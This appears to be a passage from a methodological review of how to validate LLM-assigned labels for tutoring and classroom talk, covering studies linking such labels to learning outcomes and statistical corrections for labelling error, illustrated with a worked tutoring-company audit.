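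The researchers compared Gemini's session ratings with human ones on only ten transcripts. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the move, and they point out that changing a single label could raise it from 0.38 to 0.74. With so few transcripts, the accuracy of the session scores is mostly unknown. Tutors also chose which recordings to upload, and confident tutors may have uploaded more.

Nobody in this project measured whether the pupils learned more. Three of the six moves came from Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant that suggests teaching strategies to tutors during a session, and a 2024 trial of it did measure learning. According to Thomas and colleagues, tutors who had the assistant asked more guiding questions, and their students mastered more, especially those of lower-rated tutors. But the trial's researchers did not check whether students who got more of a particular strategy gained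 more. The trial is good evidence for the assistant, but it does not show whether a label such as "asks a guiding question" predicts learning.

### How a conversation ends

In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) tested whether labeling a tutor's moves improves predictions of how a tutoring conversation will turn out, compared with using the text alone. They trained two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. One saw only the text, and the other also saw a label for each of the tutor's earlier moves.

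On AlgebraNation, an online maths forum where students post questions, the model predicted whether the replies resolved the question. It was right 75.6% of the time from the text alone and 81.0% when the labels were added, a difference of about 25 of the 464 test posts. An older, simpler network that saw only the sequence of labels was right 78.0% of the time. The labels, which mark sixteen kinds of move, therefore gave these small models about as much usable information as the whole conversation. A larger model might work out the moves from the text, and the labels would then add less.

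The other dataset, MathDial, contains dialogues between human tutors and students simulated by an LLM. Accuracy in forecasting a dialogue's outcome was 79.2% with or without the labels, because the model nearly always predicted the more common outcome. Results from simulated students are also probably weak evidence about real ones.

The labels came with the datasets, so the gain on AlgebraNation is stronger evidence for the categories than for automatic labelling. When Ikram and colleagues had GPT-4o label the tutors' turns, it matched about half of the existing labels on MathDial and 79% to 84% on AlgebraNation. With that many errors, GPT-4o's labels would probably add less to a forecast, but the researchers did not test this.

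A separate analysis of which moves were associated with success shows why such forecasts are a poor guide for tutors. On the forum, confirmatory feedback was among the moves most strongly associated with a resolved question, but tutors may write "yes, that's right" because the student has already succeeded. In MathDial, telling the student the answer was associated with failure, but tutors are more likely to do this when a student is stuck.

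### Levels of help and exam scores

A resolved question is still some way from lasting learning, which an exam measures better. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, published their test of whether the help a chatbot gives predicts later exam scores. The data came from an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The researchers then had the same model sort 14,637 of its replies into five levels of help:

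- minimal, with no useful help;
- prompting, which asks the student to think or try first;
- hinting, which points to a concept or the location of an error;
- explaining, which sets out an approach that the student must still apply;
- solving, which gives a complete answer to the student's task.

People found these levels easy to apply. Two of the researchers labelled 300 replies independently and reached a kappa of 0.901. The model did much worse, matching the agreed human label on 75.3% of the 150 replies held out for testing, with a kappa of 0.527.

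The table shows how much the level of help added to Lee and colleagues' baseline forecast for each exam.

| Exam | Students | Variance explained without level of help | Variance explained with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search algorithms | 147 | 12.3% | 14.3% | 0.07 |
| Machine learning | 173 | 30.3% | 31.4% | 0.10 |
| Applied AI | 173 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 0.15 |

None of the gains was statistically significant. Students who received more help did slightly better than expected on the first two exams and slightly worse on the third. Counting only complete solutions, or only replies with little help, produced even smaller gains.

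The largest gain, 2 points, came before the first exam, when the forecast had the least information. The only earlier results were two assignments with average marks of 98.6% and 96.5%, which hardly distinguish strong students from weak ones. If stronger students ask for different kinds of help, the label could have produced this gain just by reflecting prior achievement.

After adjustment for the other variables, the correlations between the level of help and exam scores are about 0.15 (rough 95% interval −0.01 to 0.31), 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.27) and −0.11 (−0.26 to 0.04). These results fit a modest benefit or a modest harm about equally well, so they also don't show that the level of help makes no difference to learning.

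The narrow range of help further weakens the test. The model labelled 55.2% of the replies as solving and 40.3% as explaining, and it found only 43 hints in the whole collection. Teachers argue mostly about whether a hint teaches more than a solution, and these data provide almost no evidence on that question. A better test would give some students a chatbot instructed to give hints first.

Nearly every reply was a solution or an explanation, so students' averages differed mainly in the mix of the two. The classifier was least reliable at telling them apart. Of its 73 errors on the 300 human-labelled replies, 66 confused solving with explaining, and 57 of those labelled a complete solution as an explanation. The human raters distinguished the two reliably, with a kappa of 0.894. The classifier's errors could easily have hidden a true association with exam scores, but 300 human labels across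 some 200 students are far too few to test whether human labelling would have shown a stronger association.

The rarer labels look less accurate. The classifier found 288 cases of prompting in the full collection, including three in the sample that human raters checked. The raters rejected all three and found no others. Lee and colleagues meant to oversample replies at the low levels of help, but by the classifier's labels, the lowest three levels made up only 3% of the sample, compared with 4.5% of the full collection.

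The label better predicted a much more immediate outcome, the student's next message. After an explanation, 40.5% of students' messages were questions about concepts, compared with 26.0% after a complete solution. Much of this gap reflects what students already wanted, since students who ask about a concept usually get an explanation and then ask another question about it. Among replies to the same kind of request, the gap ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. An LLM also labelled the students' messages, so any quirks the two sets of labels share could add to the association.

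### Lesson ratings and a year of learning

Hardy and Kim of Stanford University published the most demanding test in March 2026. They asked 16 LLMs to rate excerpts from transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons on established observation scales. The lessons came from a study of about 350 teachers in four American school districts. Trained experts had rated the same lessons from video, and value-added measures were available for the teachers.

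Each model rated seven aspects of teaching with three different prompts. The main analysis used four of these aspects: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, precision of mathematical language, and remediation (how well the teacher addresses the causes of pupils' errors). The researchers compared each model's ratings with the experts' ratings and with pupils' gains.

#### How Kendall's tau works

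To measure this, Hardy and Kim used Kendall's tau, which depends only on how two measures order the lessons. For every pair of lessons, one checks whether both measures put the same lesson higher:

τ = (C − D)/√(n₁n₂)

C is the number of pairs that the two measures put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. n₁ is the number of pairs to which the first measure gives different scores, and n₂ is the same count for the second measure.

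Four lessons make six pairs. If an LLM and the value-added measure agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau ranges from −1, when they disagree on every pair, to 1, when they agree on every pair. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.10 means they agree on 55% of pairs.

Tau suits this comparison because a three-point rating and a gain in test scores have no units in common. It also doesn't penalise a model that is equally strict with every lesson. To allow for noise in the value-added measures, Hardy and Kim divided each tau by the square root of the tau between two versions of the measure. One version was based on state tests and the other on a low-stakes test written for the original study. The division moves every value further from zero without changing its sign.

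#### What the ratings predicted

Expert ratings of teaching correlate only weakly with value-added measures. In the paper's preliminary checks, the tau between the two was between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on the aspect of teaching. In its main comparison, the tau for experts was between 0.03 and 0.14. A trained observer who watched the video would therefore put two lessons in the same order as pupils' gains only slightly more often than chance, and a tau of 0.05 is about as much as anyone could expect from an LLM. Earlier research that averaged several ratings per teacher found ordinary correlations of 0.09 and 0.18 for the two observation scales.

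Many of the LLM results were negative. For remediation, the median for single models was about −0.15, so lessons the models rated higher tended to come from teachers whose pupils gained less. The table shows the experts' results from the preliminary checks beside the models' average from a later analysis. In the later analysis, Hardy and Kim adjusted the value-added measures for many other influences, so only the signs in the two columns are comparable.

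| Aspect of teaching | Experts' tau with value-added | Models' average tau with adjusted value-added (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | 0.07 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.29) |
| Instructional dialogue | 0.02 | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) |
| Precision of language | 0.12 | −0.18 (−0.23 to −0.13) |
| Remediation of errors | 0.02 | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.18) |

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Within each observation scale, they are almost equally wide for every item, which suggests that they mainly reflect differences between models. But all the models scored the same lessons, so an unusual sample of teachers would shift every model's result in the same direction, and averaging over more models would not remove that error.

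The 103,148 ratings amount to about 300 for each combination of model, prompt and aspect. With 300 unrelated lessons, chance alone would move a single tau by up to about 0.08 in either direction. This margin is wider after the correction for noise, and wider still if several lessons come from the same teacher. A single value of −0.15 is weak evidence, but the same sign on all four aspects is stronger evidence.

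The most important result for validation is that ratings closer to the experts' were often more negatively associated with pupils' learning gains. Some smaller or older models matched the experts poorly, but their ratings tracked gains slightly better. Hardy and Kim looked at examples and concluded that these ratings often reflected superficial features that happened to go with higher gains, rather than the rubric. Models trained to reason at length did no better than comparable models without that training, and prompting for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either.

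Tran and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their coaching trial, where the LLM set-ups that agreed best with human raters mostly failed to reproduce the effect of coaching. The two projects used different lessons and outcomes, so the mismatch is less likely to be peculiar to one dataset. The tutoring company would risk the same mismatch if it chose between two labelling models by kappa alone.

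#### Why combining models made things worse

Hardy and Kim also tried two ways of combining models. One weighted each model's rating by the model's score on a test of teaching knowledge, which lowered the median tau for remediation from about −0.15 to −0.28. The other kept only lessons that all the models in a group rated the same, and its tau for behaviour management fell below −0.2.

Combining models did not bring their ratings closer to pupils' learning, but this does not necessarily mean that the combined models rated teaching worse than single ones. Averaging reduces random noise but not shared error, so if what the models all rate as good teaching goes with lower gains, the average will have a more negative tau than a typical single model. The unanimous vote was also tested on a different set of lessons, because it leaves out every lesson on which the models disagreed.

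#### What the 15% means

Hardy and Kim report in their abstract that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the error. To get this figure, they standardized the ratings and value-added measures and squared the difference between each rating and the corresponding value-added measure. They then estimated how much of the variation in these squared errors was associated with the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching, the lesson and combinations of these.

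| Source of variation in error | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 2% |
| Particular pairings of model and aspect of teaching | 3% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and aspect of teaching | 1% |

These shares add up to 15%, which is the error that a team could hope to reduce by finding a better model or prompt and using it for every lesson. Another 19% of the variation depended on the combination of model, aspect and lesson, and 14% on the combination of model, prompt and lesson. When the researchers kept track of whether each rating was too high or too low and included all seven aspects, they estimated that at most about 56% of the variation involved the model or prompt in some way.

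Models differ, but which one is better may change from lesson to lesson. A team can use these differences only if it knows in advance which model suits each lesson.

The estimate of the prompts' share is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 58%, because the experiment used only three prompts. These came from a 2023 study and were short, with at most a few lines on what each score meant. A prompt containing a full codebook and rated examples might do better.

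### Whether value-added measures are a fair test

How much these results matter depends partly on whether value-added measures show who teaches well, which researchers have disputed for decades. Critics argue that schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random and that adjusting for earlier test scores may not remove every difference between classes. A teacher's value-added score can also vary considerably between years or tests. Tests cover only part of what schools want from teachers. For example, a teacher who gets pupils interested in maths may not raise their scores much that spring.

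Hardy and Kim call value-added measures the gold standard for estimating a teacher's effect on achievement and cite an experimental evaluation in support. They accept that the measures are noisy, comparing their accuracy to that of year-to-year forecasts of a baseball pitcher's results, but expect a faint signal to show up over many lessons. They checked this by running seven tests on the experts' ratings, including methods that resist outliers and a comparison of high-rated and low-rated lessons. Ratings of three aspects of teaching passed all seven tests, and ratings of remediation passed five.

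Noise alone is a poor explanation for the LLM results, because it could hide a positive association but would not produce negative ones across many aspects. A critic would need to identify a source of error that pushes the results in one direction.

The models may give high ratings for things that state tests don't reward, such as long discussions. Or their ratings may reflect how often something happens rather than how well the teacher does it. For example, a model might rate a lesson highly for remediation because pupils made many mistakes for the teacher to correct, but a class that makes many mistakes may also be learning less that year. The second explanation would mean that the ratings are at fault, not the criterion.

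The experts used the same observation scales, and their ratings had small positive associations with pupils' gains. This is the best evidence against the argument that the scales simply favour a kind of teaching that tests ignore, since that should have affected the experts' ratings too. The evidence is strongest for behaviour management and precision of language. For the other two aspects, the experts' tau in the preliminary checks was only 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

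#### Short transcripts and whole years

The experts also had more information than the LLMs, because they watched the videos. The LLMs read a short stretch of talk, while the experts scored periods of 7.5 or 15 minutes, depending on the scale. Hardy and Kim reran some older language models, trained on expert ratings, to check that transcripts alone contain enough information for the task. Their check makes it less likely that the task was impossible from transcripts. But behaviour management, which depends heavily on things a transcript leaves out, had the most negative result in the adjusted analysis.

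Comparing part of one lesson with a measure that covers a whole year should mostly weaken the association, as noise does. In the later analysis, Hardy and Kim used the expert ratings to estimate how far each part of a lesson was from the teacher's usual standard, and adjusted for the difference. They also adjusted for the make-up of the class and school, the time of year and other variables. The average tau stayed negative for all seven aspects, from −0.12 to −0.36.

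However, the adjustment may have removed too much, because it included measures of how well teachers understood maths and their pupils' common misconceptions. Such knowledge probably helps teachers explain things better, so removing it from the value-added measures also removes some of what a good lesson rating should predict. The analysis reasonably addresses the concern about untypical lessons, but its large negative values are not necessarily better estimates than the smaller ones from the main comparison.

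#### Older models

The 16 models in the experiment included LearnLM, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and some of the GPT-3.5 generation, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models would probably follow the observation scales more closely. It is much less certain that their ratings would also be more closely related to pupils' learning, because this was not true of the models in the experiment that matched the experts better. All the lessons were fourth- and fifth-grade maths in the United States, and the results may not apply to one-to-one tutoring, where a transcript captures more of what happens.

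Hardy and Kim have released their prompts, test set and model outputs, so the experiment is fairly easy to repeat with current models. A repeat would be more informative if trained raters also scored the bare transcripts, because this would help show whether a failure to predict gains came from the models or from the transcripts.

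## Correcting results for labelling errors

A model's mistakes can make a label appear linked to students' results when it isn't. In a simpler case than the tutoring company's audit, high scorers and low scorers each have 10,000 tutor turns, and tutors in both groups ask for an explanation in 10% of turns. The model makes no false flags, but it finds 85% of the requests in high scorers' sessions and only 60% in low scorers' sessions, perhaps because tutors ask struggling students less directly. The measured rates are therefore 8.5% and 6%. The company would conclude that high scorers get more requests to explain, and with 20,000 turns the gap looks much too large to be chance.

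This is differential error, and overall agreement can hide it. Across the two groups, the model and the reviewers would agree on 97% of turns, with a kappa of 0.83, which would satisfy a team that requires 0.80. The problem appears only when the company calculates recall for each group separately.

Errors that are equally common in both groups do less harm. If the model found 72.5% of requests in each group, the measured rate would be 7.25% for both. If the true rates were 12% and 8%, the measured rates would be 8.7% and 5.8%, so the gap would be too small but in the right direction. Random error in a predictor also usually weakens its association with an outcome. In a simulation from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), random error in scores for how specific students' learning goals were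 cut the slope for later performance from 0.49 to 0.29. A larger sample can make up for some of the lost power, but with differential error it only narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

A more accurate model can therefore bias an estimate more than a less accurate one. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug's true effect on a side effect was 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time and erred at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 94% of the time but gave 0.37, because it missed side effects mainly in patients who had taken the drug. A third was also right 94% of the time but gave 1.43, because it missed them mainly in patients who had not taken it.

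### How often errors change a conclusion

Yang and Wang found a milder version of the problem in education. They had eight LLMs rescore essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils. With the original human scores, the programme's effect on social studies writing was 0.44. The benefit was also significant with each LLM's scores, but smaller, at 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) but gave a fairly modest estimate, while Gemma 3 27B's gave the largest estimate with a correlation of 0.65. If the models' errors were pure noise, the model with the highest correlation should have shrunk the effect least. Each estimate has its own margin of error, so this one reversal proves little, but it resembles the mismatch that Tran and colleagues found in their coaching trial.

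The broadest evidence comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 models, each using several prompts, labelled texts for 37 social science tasks, such as judging the stance of a tweet. The study tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. A conclusion counted as wrong if the difference was significant with the LLM's labels or with human labels but not both, or if the two sets of labels pointed in opposite directions. The error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels produced false positives for 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference, missed 32% of the real differences and reversed 4%.

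The 31% compares with about 53% for random labels. The researchers treated the human result as the truth, although a human result that only just reaches significance could easily change with a new sample of texts. Errors were most common near the usual threshold of p = 0.05, but they also occurred far from it. The models are now old, and newer ones probably do better, but going from about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the Llama models' error rate only from 37% to 32%.

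Baumann and colleagues call the problem LLM hacking because a researcher could also cause it on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. The tutoring company should therefore choose its model and prompt before it looks at any test scores. It also can't rely on a task being easy for people, since the error rate had no significant correlation with agreement between human raters.

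Labelling errors can lead to wrong conclusions, as an older study shows. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) examined interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, and their code for low educational ambitions was significantly more common among refugees. With labels from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the association turned slightly negative and was no longer significant. With ChatGPT's labels, parents also appeared to have lower ambitions for sons, which the human coding did not support.

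ChatGPT's average accuracy across the 19 codes was 91%, but its errors were often related to who was speaking. For small models trained on the sociologists' coding, errors were related to the speaker on only one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce. GPT-3.5 is obsolete and was given machine translations of the interviews, but the test for speaker-related errors is still useful. A company can run it on any audited sample by regressing the model's errors on students' characteristics.

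### The corrected value

An audit can do more than reveal such errors. If reviewers checked a random sample of cases, a researcher can use the differences between their labels and the model's to correct the final result. The basic formula is:

corrected value = model's prediction + (human label − model's prediction)/inclusion probability

The second part applies only to audited cases, and all other cases keep the model's prediction. In the tutoring company's audit, reviewers checked 1 in 10 flagged turns and 1 in 45 unflagged ones, which gives the following values.

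| Kind of turn | Number of turns | Corrected value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not reviewed | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Flagged, reviewers agree | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Flagged, reviewers reject | 50 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −450 |
| Not flagged, not reviewed | 17,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged, reviewers agree | 388 | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged, reviewers find a request | 12 | 0 + 45 = 45 | 540 |
| All turns | 20,000 | | 2,040 |

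The corrected count is 2,040, which equals the 2,000 flags minus an estimated 500 false flags plus an estimated 540 missed cases. Its 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 320.

A value of 45 for one turn makes no sense as a label and is useful only in totals, averages and regressions. The company cannot use the correction to find which unreviewed turns are labelled wrongly.

Two closely related methods build on this formula. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, first calculates the result from the model's labels as if they were all correct. It then uses the audited cases to estimate the error in that result and subtracts it.

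*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which replaces the LLM's label in the formula with a prediction of the human label, learned from the audited cases. This prediction can use the LLM's label and anything else known about the turn. In the simplest version, the tutoring company would predict 0.75 for every flagged turn and 0.03 for every unflagged turn, the shares that reviewers judged to be requests. The total is again 2,040. Each turn's prediction comes from a model trained on other cases, so the turn's own human label does not affect it. Poor predictions make the final estimate less precise but do not bias it in a large enough sample.

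The formula also removes the false link between requests and achievement. Suppose reviewers check 1 in 10 of the unflagged turns in each group. They find 40 missed requests among 940 turns from low scorers' sessions and 15 among 915 from high scorers' sessions. The corrected totals are 600 + 400 = 1,000 requests for low scorers and 850 + 150 = 1,000 for high scorers, so both groups have a rate of 10%. The 95% margin on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. Reviewing only 400 unflagged turns, as in the company's audit, would have left a margin of about 3 points, wider than the false gap of 2.5.

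### What the correction assumes

The main requirement is that every case has a known, non-zero chance of being reviewed, which rules out hand-picked samples. Egami and colleagues also assume that the whole collection is available when the audit begins. An audit of this year's sessions therefore can't correct next year's labels, because tutors, students or the model may change.

In return, the method requires no assumptions about the LLM's errors, which may be frequent and related to any variable in the analysis. Without correction, even highly accurate labels can give misleading results. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

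The margins still depend on how the company drew its sample. If it reviewed whole sessions instead of scattered turns, it has to calculate the margins from sessions. A very small audit is also risky. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods using at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

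### When the label is the predictor

So far, the label has been the outcome, because the question was whether its rate differed between groups. Predictive validity tests instead use the label as a predictor, for example of whether a student gets the next step right. Using the corrected values as the predictor in such a regression gives a badly wrong answer.

The slope in a simple regression is the covariance of the label and the outcome divided by the variance of the label. The corrected values give the right covariance on average, but not the right variance, because calculating the variance involves squaring them. A missed request adds 45², or 2,025, to the sum of squares, where a true label would add 1. With the values in the table, the variance comes out about 16 times too large, so the slope would be about one-sixteenth of its true size.

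To correct the regression, the company calculates the covariance and the variance from the model's labels, then uses the audited turns to correct each one separately. Egami and colleagues designed their 2023 method for labels used as outcomes. According to Fang and colleagues, the R packages dsl and pspa can now correct predictors as well as outcomes, while the Python package ppi_py corrects only outcomes.

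Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an example of errors in a predictor. A small LLM labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, and a regression used the label to predict salary. The estimated pay premium for remote jobs was about 9% before correction and about 15% after it. A precision check would have revealed almost no problem, since nearly all the jobs labelled remote were remote. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than comparable ones that it found. Well-paid jobs tended to have long advertisements that mentioned remote work only once.

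Tutoring labels could have the same problem. Skilled tutors may prefer indirect questions such as "Where did the 12 come from?", which the model tends to miss. If their students also do better on the test, the model would miss some of the best examples of the move and count them as turns without it, making the label seem to matter less than it does. Farahat therefore recommends auditing both flagged and unflagged cases, and hiding the outcome from the reviewers. A reader's labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, though the evidence for this difference was inconclusive. Claude read the audited advertisements first, so the reference labels may contain some LLM errors, although Farahat made or reconciled every final decision.

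### Labels averaged for each student

The company's main test is harder still to correct, because the predictor is each student's percentage of flagged turns. The test has 200 students, each with 100 turns and one test score, so an audit of 600 turns covers only about three turns per student. That is far too few to correct individual percentages. If a student had 10 flagged turns and the audit found one missed request, the correction would raise their percentage from 10% to 55%. If the audit instead rejected one of the flags, their percentage would drop to 0%. On average, the correction would add random error with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points to each student's figure. Real differences between students are probably only a few points, so this error would obscure them.

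A better design makes the student the unit of the audit. The company could randomly select two of each tutor's ten students and have people label all 100 turns for each. Every student would have a 1 in 5 chance of selection, and the company could compare the human and model percentages for 40 students. It could then use those 40 differences, each with a weight of 5, to correct the totals in the regression.

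This requires 4,000 reviewed turns instead of 600, and the interval may still be very wide with 40 students. An easier alternative is to predict the student's next step from each turn, so that every label has its own outcome, but this answers a different question and is weaker evidence about lasting learning. The company can still use the original audit to check whether recall differs between high and low scorers, and should at least report that before interpreting an uncorrected regression.

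### How well corrections work in practice

Correction is only worthwhile if it gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. With a simple random sample of 600 turns, the human labels alone would estimate the company's total number of requests to within about 480 either way. Adding the corrected model labels would reduce this margin to about 365, which is as precise as using about 1,060 human labels. If the model's precision and recall were both only 50%, the direct correction would give a margin of about 510, so the company would do better without the model. Design-based supervised learning largely avoids this problem, because its learned predictions give less weight to a poor label.

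Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four text collections, with labels from four models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They measured how close each method came to a regression that used expert labels for every text. On average, both came closer than a regression that used only a small set of expert labels, and design-based supervised learning came closest. But on the misinformation collection, it did worse than both alternatives at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why.

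Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about corrections. Mixing human labels with uncorrected LLM labels produced false positives for at least 30% of hypotheses with no real difference, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Correcting the mixture sharply reduced false positives but increased the rate of missed or reversed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error.

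The two results conflict less than they appear to. Some of the added misses occur because corrected intervals account for labelling error, whereas an uncorrected analysis finds more real effects partly by declaring too many effects of any kind. The experiment also favoured human labels, because the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a collection. When people have labelled 1,000 of 1,600 texts, a model can add very little. The tutoring company's reviewers labelled only 3% of its turns, so a decent model can add more there.

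A company could calculate both the human-only and the corrected results, but it should choose the main analysis in advance. Otherwise it may be tempted to report whichever result is significant.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

Most teams store only the category the model chose. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested whether it helps to keep the model's probability for each category. The study used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, giving nine model-dataset pairs.

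Probabilities gave more accurate regressions than single labels in all nine pairings with correction, but in only five without it. With correction, they reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% when the method was a direct correction like prediction-powered inference, and by 1% to 4% when it was design-based supervised learning. Probabilities helped the second method less, probably because it already estimates how reliable each label is.

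Using the model's probabilities instead of single labels reduces noise by making the corrections smaller, as long as the model gives ordinary turns probabilities close to zero. Suppose the model gives "Where did the 12 come from?" a 0.4 probability of being a request to explain. A single label would round this down to 0, and the corrected value for an audited turn would be 45. With the probability, the corrected value is 0.4 + 0.6 × 45, or about 27.

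With design-based supervised learning, keeping the probabilities saved only 6% to 12% of the human labels for news sentences and protests at the smaller audit sizes, and sometimes none for online comments. But keeping them takes no additional human work, so a company has little reason to discard them.

Correction can also increase error. For protest reports, uncorrected regressions came closer to the full human results than corrected ones with all three models, because the models' bias was smaller than the noise from using only 450 human labels. Without an audit, a researcher would not know the bias was this small, and labelling more reports with the model would not remove it. For online comments, directly correcting single labels gave larger errors for every model than using human labels alone.

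### Correcting without human labels

Some methods try to avoid human labels altogether. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from different LLMs. It estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement between the models and corrects the regression accordingly. A majority vote may reduce the number of mistakes, but it does not correct for any remaining relation between the mistakes and the outcome.

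The method assumes that the models' errors are independent of one another, given the true label and the measured features of the text. The models can all make more errors on long or complicated turns, provided that the analysis includes those features. This is a strong assumption for tutoring. The three models that Cohn and colleagues tested shared a bias towards "conceptual gap", and part of it may have come from the codebook they all used, which no feature of the transcript would capture. Egami and Shin offer statistical checks of the assumption for teams with more than three sets of labels, and they describe their method as a complement to corrections based on human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that design-based methods need fewer assumptions when a team has a random human-labelled sample and only wants to know how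 common a label is.

### Errors in the human reference

Corrections based on an audit treat the reviewers' final labels as true. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this assumption for the common situation where two people label each audited case and an expert adjudicates only some of them. The method applies the correction formula twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the two reviewers' labels, then using those corrected labels to correct the model's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated cases, provided that the reviewers' labels were informative.

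The tutoring company's audit doesn't yet meet the conditions for this. Its adjudicator sees only the turns on which the two reviewers disagree, so a turn that both misread in the same way has no chance of being corrected. The company would need to also send the adjudicator a random share of the agreed turns, and record that share.

Even then, the target is the label that the adjudication procedure would give, and Chew and Williams point out that this procedure may not capture the intended construct. Wang and Li add that correction can't remove errors built into the human reference. Suppose six of the company's 12 missed moves were really hints that an answer was wrong, but the codebook classified them as requests to explain. The corrected total should then be 1,770, not 2,040, and reviewing more turns with the same codebook would only narrow the interval around 2,040. The reference can also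 contain differential error. If reviewers interpret a tutor's question as a real question when the student is fluent but as a hint when the student is hesitant, the corrected results will again show a false link with achievement, even if the reviewers never saw a test score.

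## Combining the evidence into a decision

Correcting for the model's errors gives the tutoring company the results it would expect from its reviewers' labels. Whether the company should use the label still depends on what it's for. A researcher can tolerate one wrong flag in four if an audit has measured the errors, but a tutor who finds a wrong flag in a feedback report may stop reading the report.

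### From a use to a decision

A full validation has nine steps.

1. Name the use. "Validate the label" is too vague to test. "Show each tutor three turns in which they asked a student to explain" is specific enough.
2. Write down the claims that the use depends on. The feedback report needs nearly all of the flagged turns it shows to be real requests, but it doesn't need the model to find every request.
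3. For each claim, choose a test and a result that would count as failure. Fix the main analysis at the same time.
4. Run a pilot audit on a small sample, along with some edited turns.
5. Use the pilot to revise the codebook and the prompt, then freeze both.
6. Draw a fresh sample with known inclusion probabilities and have people label it without seeing the model's labels.
7. Compute agreement between the people, then between the people and the model, with an interval for each figure and separate error rates for each group of students.
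8. Test whether the label predicts the chosen outcome, using the human labels to correct the estimate.
9. Compare every result with its failure condition, and decide on each use separately.

Cohn and colleagues kept the pilot separate from the fresh sample by setting aside 330 tutoring segments for development, none of which entered the final set of 100. They revised the codebook and prompt over about ten rounds, testing each revision on segments that had not led to it. They drew the prompt's worked examples only from the development segments. They also set a kappa benchmark of 0.70 in advance, so they could not lower it when every model fell short.

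Suppose the tutoring company ran a pilot like this before its audit, so the 600 turns are its fresh sample. It is considering three uses and wrote these conditions beforehand.

| Use | What has to be true | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Research on averages | The corrected rate of requests to explain is precise | A margin of more than 2 percentage points |
| Feedback to tutors | Nearly all the flagged turns that tutors see are real requests | A precision interval that extends below 90% |
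| Choosing individual students for extra sessions | A student's share of flagged turns is reliable and improves on a forecast from earlier scores | Reliability below 0.80, or an interval for the improvement that includes zero |

These numbers are based on the company's judgement of how much harm an error would do. Another company could reasonably choose different numbers, but it should choose them before the audit. A team that keeps adjusting the model or prompt after a failure will probably find a version that passes.

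### Why an average would hide a failure

Combining the audit, the agreement statistics and the predictive test into one quality score can hide differences that matter to the decision. If a team scores each result from 0 to 100, a label with 95 in the audit, 85 for agreement and 0 for prediction has the same average, 60, as a label with 60 for all three. Yet someone collecting examples for a training course could use the first label and should avoid the second. The first label's problem may lie in the construct or the outcome measure, while the second probably needs a better codebook or prompt.

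The three results also have no common unit. A value of 0.20 is a poor kappa but a respectable correlation with a test taken weeks later, so the decision would depend largely on how the results were converted to a common scale. Thomas and colleagues call the kinds of evidence "not interchangeable" because each addresses a different threat.

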